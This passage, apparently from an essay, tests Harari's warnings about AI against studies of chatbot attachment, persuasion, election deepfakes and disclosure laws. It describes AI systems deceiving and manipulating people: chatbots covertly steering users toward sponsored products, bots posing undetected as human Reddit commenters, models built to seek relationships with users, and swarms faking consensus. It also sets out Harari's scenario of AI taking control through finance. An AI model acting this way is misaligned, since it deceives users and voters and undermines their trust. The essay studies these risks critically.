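Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran one of the first large trials of whether ordinary users become attached to chatbots, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who chose to use the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not randomise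 the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Every participant also had a chatbot, so the trial could not compare users with non-users.

A larger trial at the UK's AI Security Institute, by Kirk and colleagues (2025), addressed part of this problem. They varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user and tested the effects on more than 3,500 people for up to a month. Participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less over time but showed growing signs of attachment to them. Their psychological health showed no measurable benefit. This is close to what Harari meant by fake intimacy, and is causal evidence that a company can produce attachment by design.

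Users' attachment to GPT-4o was part of the reason OpenAI reversed a product decision. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the loss of a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, to further protests. Some protesters simply preferred the model's writing or had built their work around it, so the size of the reaction doesn't measure how attached users were.

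None of this shows anyone using attachment to change votes or purchases, which is what Harari warned about. In a passage of the essay reprinted by Marketing Magazine, he predicted that AIs would compete to fake intimacy to sell people politicians and products. Lachman (2026) says in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that chatbots already appeal to guilt and the fear of missing out. These tactics may exploit attachment, but their use doesn't show that attachment makes them effective.

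AI can also sell products to people without first winning their attachment. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a traditional search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had made a fifth of the books sponsored products without telling the participants. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the choice of sponsored books, even though the participants had no relationship with it.

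A test of Harari's full claim would let people become attached to a chatbot, have it recommend a candidate or a product, and compare the results with those of the same recommendation from an unfamiliar chatbot. The eight-week trial was long enough for a relationship to form, but it tested covert argument rather than affection. Harari's premise is still plausible, since people listen to their friends, but there is very little evidence that attachment to an AI affects how people vote or what they buy.

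### The oracle

People could come to rely on the AI oracle Harari describes out of habit alone, without feeling any affection for it. "Why bother searching, when I can just ask the oracle?" he wrote, adding that Google was terrified and that the news and advertising industries should be too.

Two years later, his forecast about news was still far from coming true. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets, 7% said they used AI chatbots for news each week, including 15% of people under 25. That was a substantial audience for such a new product, and the higher share among young people suggested it would grow, but most people still got their news elsewhere.

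Harari did not foresee how search and advertising would change. Google put AI-written answers at the top of its own search results, whereas he wrote as if the AI oracle would come from outside and ruin the company. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. The oracle is becoming a place to advertise, and Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggests that it could be a very effective one.

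Their result looks hard to reconcile with the eight-week political trial, since both involved a chatbot with a hidden agenda. The most likely explanation is that someone choosing an e-book wants a recommendation and may have no strong preference, whereas the political chatbot argued against an opinion its user already held. If so, Harari's oracle would have most power over questions on which people have not yet made up their minds. These include many purchases and probably a good deal of politics, such as a local election in which the voter has heard of none of the candidates.

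People can also choose among several AI advisers, but competition helps only if the advisers differ and people consult more than one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if everyone relies on the same few systems, the companies that make them could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. This is a more concrete version of Harari's fear of a single adviser.

### Mind and intelligence

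All these effects appeared in systems well short of superintelligence, and some needed little capability. Hackenburg and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small enough to run on a laptop. A second model chose the most promising of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, which raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could do the same and avoid the large companies' safeguards.

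Harari set the threshold at the average human. The best models have since outperformed the best human debaters, but only in text and largely because they write so quickly. Being superhuman at this one narrow task is enough for his near-term claim, but it is far from superintelligence.

Consciousness plays no part in the explanation either. The number of claims in a conversation accounts for most of the AI's advantage over humans, and a system can produce claims whether or not it feels anything. In Tomaino's experiments, the AI was more persuasive because people believed it had no real opinion. Attachment may depend on people believing the AI is conscious, because Lemoine would hardly have given up his job for a program he thought felt nothing. But even then only the belief is needed, so Harari is right that the machine itself doesn't have to have feelings.

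### From language to loss of control

By 2026 Harari was talking much more about superintelligence. In August he gave an interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, which the Russian site ИноСМИ translated as *ИИ нас победит* (2026), or "AI will defeat us". He predicted that AI would take control within ten years if its development kept accelerating, but he did not consider this inevitable and said that humans were still in charge.

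His main example was money. He argued that few people understand the bond market even now, because doing so takes large amounts of data and difficult mathematics. AI can handle both easily, so people will hand over more financial decisions to it, and it will devise financial instruments that no human can follow. People might end up like cows, which don't understand the chequebooks and shares that govern their lives. In the next crash, nobody would be able to tell a president what had gone wrong or why the AI was recommending a particular remedy.

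In this newer argument, AI gains control of finance because people delegate decisions they no longer understand, whereas in the 2023 essay it gained control of shared fictions through its command of language. The newer argument is more convincing because it explains why humans would give up authority. It also broadens the earlier idea of AI as an oracle. Harari said that trust was already moving from people to machines, citing people who distrust editors but trust the algorithms that choose their news. Those algorithms are much older than chatbots, so the example shows dependence on AI in general more than the power of its language.

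In October Harari appeared in London with the Nobel-winning journalist Maria Ressa. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), an edited extract of the event, he said there was no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and gave the example that chickens don't control humans. But governments control scientists who are cleverer than their ministers, so the rule is too strong as he put it. He would presumably reply that those scientists are only slightly cleverer, while the gap between humans and AI could be as wide as that between chickens and humans. That reply assumes AI will become vastly more capable than people, an assumption the 2023 essay did not need.

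Harari still makes the old argument alongside this one. At the same event he repeated that AI would take over everything made of words, and said it could now understand and generate language better than humans. But the two arguments lead to different advice. In London he opposed a race to superintelligence and recommended using existing AI for good purposes, such as medicine and transport. Existing AI also out-argued the debaters and sold the sponsored books, so stopping the race would leave the dangers he described in 2023 largely in place.

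## Has AI damaged democratic conversation, and would Harari's remedies protect it?

### What the democracy argument needs

Harari argues that democracy is a conversation, unlike a dictatorship, where one person dictates. Because conversation relies on language, he argues, democracy ends once citizens cannot tell a human from a machine and so can no longer take part meaningfully. In Montreux he added that democracies should act quickly because they need a public conversation to regulate anything. If they wait until AI has wrecked that conversation, only authoritarian kinds of regulation may be left.

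The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. People have long argued with others they couldn't identify. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist Papers* under the pseudonym Publius, and readers could judge the arguments without knowing who had made them. Readers could judge a bot's arguments in the same way. For bots to destroy the conversation, there must be a lot of them, people must hear them, and the bots must either mislead people on a large scale or make them stop trusting one another.

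Hidden bots do more harm when people use a conversation to find out what their fellow citizens think. A politician can learn something about public opinion from a hundred posts against a new tax if a hundred people wrote them, but almost nothing if one person's software did. Harari does not make this point, but it is the best support for his worry, because the software's posts mislead even if every statement in them is true.

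### Can people tell?

Harari was right that people would soon be unable to recognise a machine in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time after five minutes, more often than they chose the real person. Without this role, they chose it only 36% of the time. The model passed for human because the researchers had instructed it to, and a law can forbid such instructions.

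Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the covert Reddit bots described in the previous section. The bots posted in r/changemyview, where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its rules forbade undisclosed AI. In a draft of their results, the researchers wrote that no user had said they suspected AI wrote the comments, and that the bots changed people's minds three to six times as often as ordinary commenters did. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Many users were furious, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

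Conversation on the forum survived a few dozen undetected bots, but the users' anger is evidence for part of Harari's argument. They had come to be persuaded, and many had been, yet they felt cheated when they learned that bots had done it. People evidently care about who is arguing with them as well as how good the arguments are.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Harari asked his readers to imagine what mass-produced political content and fake news would do to the American presidential race of 2024. The visible effects were small. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections around the world. They report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for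 example, openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. The other 39 were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that anyone could have made similar material without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In a separate count of falsehoods about the American race, cheap fakes, such as a speech slowed down to make Kamala Harris seem to slur her words, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

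The most notorious AI fake of the race was a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and nobody repeated the tactic. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the spread of two major falsehoods in the final weeks, one about people eating pets and the other about hurricane relief. Another researcher thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

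However, a list of known deepfakes can't settle whether AI has damaged democratic conversation. It omits any that nobody noticed, and it contains few of the long private conversations that worried Harari most. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimate the cost of each fake separately, but a human impersonator who can record one message cheaply cannot hold a different conversation with each of a million voters.

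Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 campaigns. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that the group had counted 220 of them for the midterms by 11 October. Spending eventually reached $187 million, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The true total is probably higher. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project calls its own figures an undercount, because it had to find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and visual signs of AI.

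About 90% of the AI-generated ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, and the Republicans lost heavily. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign used AI to show the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender, but Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, adds that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology.

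The results are consistent with the ads having had little effect, but they don't prove it, because the same candidates might have lost by more without them. The ads also tested AI-made propaganda, not bots that pass for fellow citizens.

Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to say, "I'm not going to believe anything". An election result would not reveal this doubt, but politicians can exploit it by dismissing a genuine recording as AI, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. A review of studies covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries makes Ridout's worry more plausible. It found that people are good at telling true news from false, but err towards disbelieving true news. A flood of fakes may therefore do more harm by making people distrust real news than by making them believe false news, and counts of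 ads and deepfakes can't measure that harm.

### Supply, demand and swarms

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), published six months after Harari's essay, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that AI would matter less than people feared. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful and that a small minority of people consumed most of them, seeking out stories that fitted their existing views. More false stories would therefore mostly compete for the same readers. AI could make the stories more convincing, but crude ones already satisfied the demand.

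Simon and Altay's later paper, *Don't Panic Yet*, supports this with research on political advertising. In one experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with very little effect. Voters have party loyalties, friends and interests that advertisements cannot easily outweigh.

Pierre Lemieux, the economist who wrote Econlib's early response to Harari, received a version of this objection in May 2023 from a reader who wrote that political content had never been in short supply. Lemieux replied that numbers still matter. If a hundred million bots argued online that QAnon spoke the truth, people would see the idea so often that it would seem more credible. The reader answered, "Attention is scarce, not text," and asked where the bots would find anyone to read them.

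Schroeder and colleagues (2026) developed a worry like Lemieux's into a detailed warning in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a *Science* article whose authors include Maria Ressa. A swarm is a group of AI-run accounts that work together for one operator. Older bot networks were easy to detect because they posted the same text repeatedly. The accounts in a swarm could each have a lasting identity and a memory, join a community, learn what its members respond to, and vary their messages while pursuing a common goal. Schroeder and colleagues most fear that swarms will create a false consensus, in which people adopt a view because everybody around them seems to hold it.

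This answers part of the objection. Simon and colleagues were mainly considering false stories that people choose to read, whereas a swarm would enter communities where people already talk and change their impression of what others believe, which it could do without spreading false news. But the operator would still need to get past the platform's defences and win the attention of real members, and Schroeder and colleagues offer more evidence that swarms are feasible than that they have changed anyone's politics. The Zurich bots, which come closest to a field test, did get attention, but they were posting in a forum designed for people to engage with each other's comments.

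*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a recent Iranian operation in which operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them before OpenAI detected and stopped the operation. Nobody has shown that the stories influenced their readers, but the case gives reason to doubt that the difficulty of reaching an audience will always limit the spread of easily produced AI text, since an understaffed newspaper may publish it to its own readers.

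### Safety checks before release

Harari's main remedy is an agency for AI like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Before the FDA approves a drug, the company must say which condition the drug treats and compare patients who take it with patients who don't. The FDA then weighs the drug's benefits against its side effects for that use.

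A chatbot has no such defined use. The same model can explain a tax form, comfort a widow and write propaganda, and the benefits and dangers of each use are largely unrelated to those of the others. A bigger difficulty is that harm to public debate appears only after many people use the product. Researchers can predict from a trial on 3,000 patients what a pill will do to three million, because each body reacts more or less separately. But they can't learn from 3,000 chatbot users what will happen once half the country takes its advice from the same chatbot, or once rival campaigns fill every forum with bots.

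In the talk Harari also compared AI with a virus, which a laboratory may study but may not release. This comparison fits public debate better, because a virus, like a swarm of bots, can harm people who never chose to use it. But a virus, unlike a chatbot, benefits nobody, so the comparison doesn't help a regulator decide how much risk to accept.

Testing could still catch some dangers. A regulator could require experiments like those in the previous section, which were in effect clinical trials of persuasion, and could check whether a model will pose as a human voter when asked. Harm that builds up slowly would be better handled the way drug regulators handle medicines after approval, when they collect reports of side effects and can withdraw a drug. A government could similarly order a company to change its chatbot, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

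Lemieux objected to the remedy for a different reason. He thought Harari's fear was justified, but called it a "tragic illusion" to expect the state to use its control of AI to protect people. He thought its rulers might instead turn the machines on anyone who disobeyed, and that it was safer to leave AI free, in the hands of many people, companies and institutions. His objection is serious against any agency that could block a chatbot over its political answers, because a government facing an election would have an obvious motive to misuse that power. It is less persuasive against testing itself. The agency that approves medicines does not own them, and a law could limit an AI regulator to published tests that courts can review. Lemieux's alternative would also do little to stop a private group from running the hundred million bots he had himself imagined.

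After the talk in Montreux, an audience member asked Harari how anyone could regulate AI when people could train it in their basements. He replied that powerful AI still took so much computing power and money that only a few corporations and governments could make it. Training the best models is still expensive, but running a smaller one is not. An agency that vetted only new releases from large companies would miss the laptop-sized model in the previous section, which matched a version of GPT-4o at persuasion.

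Harari had already answered another objection, that slowing down would make democracies fall behind dictatorships. He said the opposite was true, because unregulated AI would cause chaos that authoritarian regimes could contain more easily than open societies. He may be right about who copes better with chaos, but there was little sign of chaos in the elections of 2024 and 2026. His reply also addresses only the release of AI to the public. A democracy could restrict that and still compete in military or scientific AI.

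As of December 2026, the United States has nothing like the agency Harari wanted. Congress has not required testing before release, although the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models beforehand under voluntary agreements with their developers. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and its voluntary code of practice counts harmful manipulation among those risks. But companies still don't need a regulator's approval to release such a model there.

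### Telling people that it is an AI

Harari's first regulation would legally require an AI to tell people that it is an AI. This disclosure rule might serve to make AI less persuasive, or simply to let people know whom they are talking to.

Telling people that a message comes from AI probably does not protect them from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people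 changed their minds. Tomaino's experiments even suggest that people are easier to persuade when they know they are talking to AI.

Harari mostly had the second aim in mind, and these results don't count against it. If bots identify themselves, people can leave the conversation, decide not to confide in them, or ignore them when judging public opinion. A politician reading a hundred posts against a tax would know how many came from citizens. Disclosure would also have given the Reddit users the choice that the researchers denied them.

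Harari thought the rule should be uncontroversial because bots, unlike humans, have no freedom of expression. But somebody runs every bot, as Bender's objection about corporate responsibility implies, and that person does have freedom of expression. Still, requiring a bot to identify itself leaves its owner free to publish any opinion, so it restricts speech much less than a ban would.

California had a limited version of this rule almost four years before Harari proposed it. Since July 2019, its law has forbidden anyone to use a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. People who disclose that they are using a bot avoid liability. The law would not cover a bot that argues about religion or family life without trying to sell anything or influence a vote. A second California law, in force since January 2026, covers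 companion chatbots, the kind most likely to create fake intimacy. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to what Harari asked for. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies to design AI systems that talk to people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It also requires makers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving products already on the market more time to comply with the marking rule, but it did not propose changing the date for chatbots.

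American rules on political advertising show how difficult labels are to apply. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-generated media in political ads, most of which required a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). There was no federal law of this kind. More than 70% of the ads using AI that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by October carried no disclaimer. Many of these ads may have been legal, because the state laws mainly concern deepfakes, while the count includes ads that used AI only for a stock scene such as a handshake.

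A label can also leave out what a voter most needs to know. In March, The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described a Republican ad, labelled "AI-generated", in which a computer-altered Talarico read aloud posts he had written years earlier. The label was correct, but viewers couldn't learn from it that the posts were real, or that he had never said "So true" about them on camera.

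Those who most want to deceive will ignore the rule, and they are hard to catch. When the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, Ahmed reports. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest, among other defences, that platforms offer people ways to prove they are human. That would make swarms harder to run, but it could endanger people who have good reason to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan found that journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to present news that might have provoked the government. The journalists could have labelled the avatars as AI without revealing who they were, but proving that a real person was behind each one would have been much riskier if the government could obtain the records.
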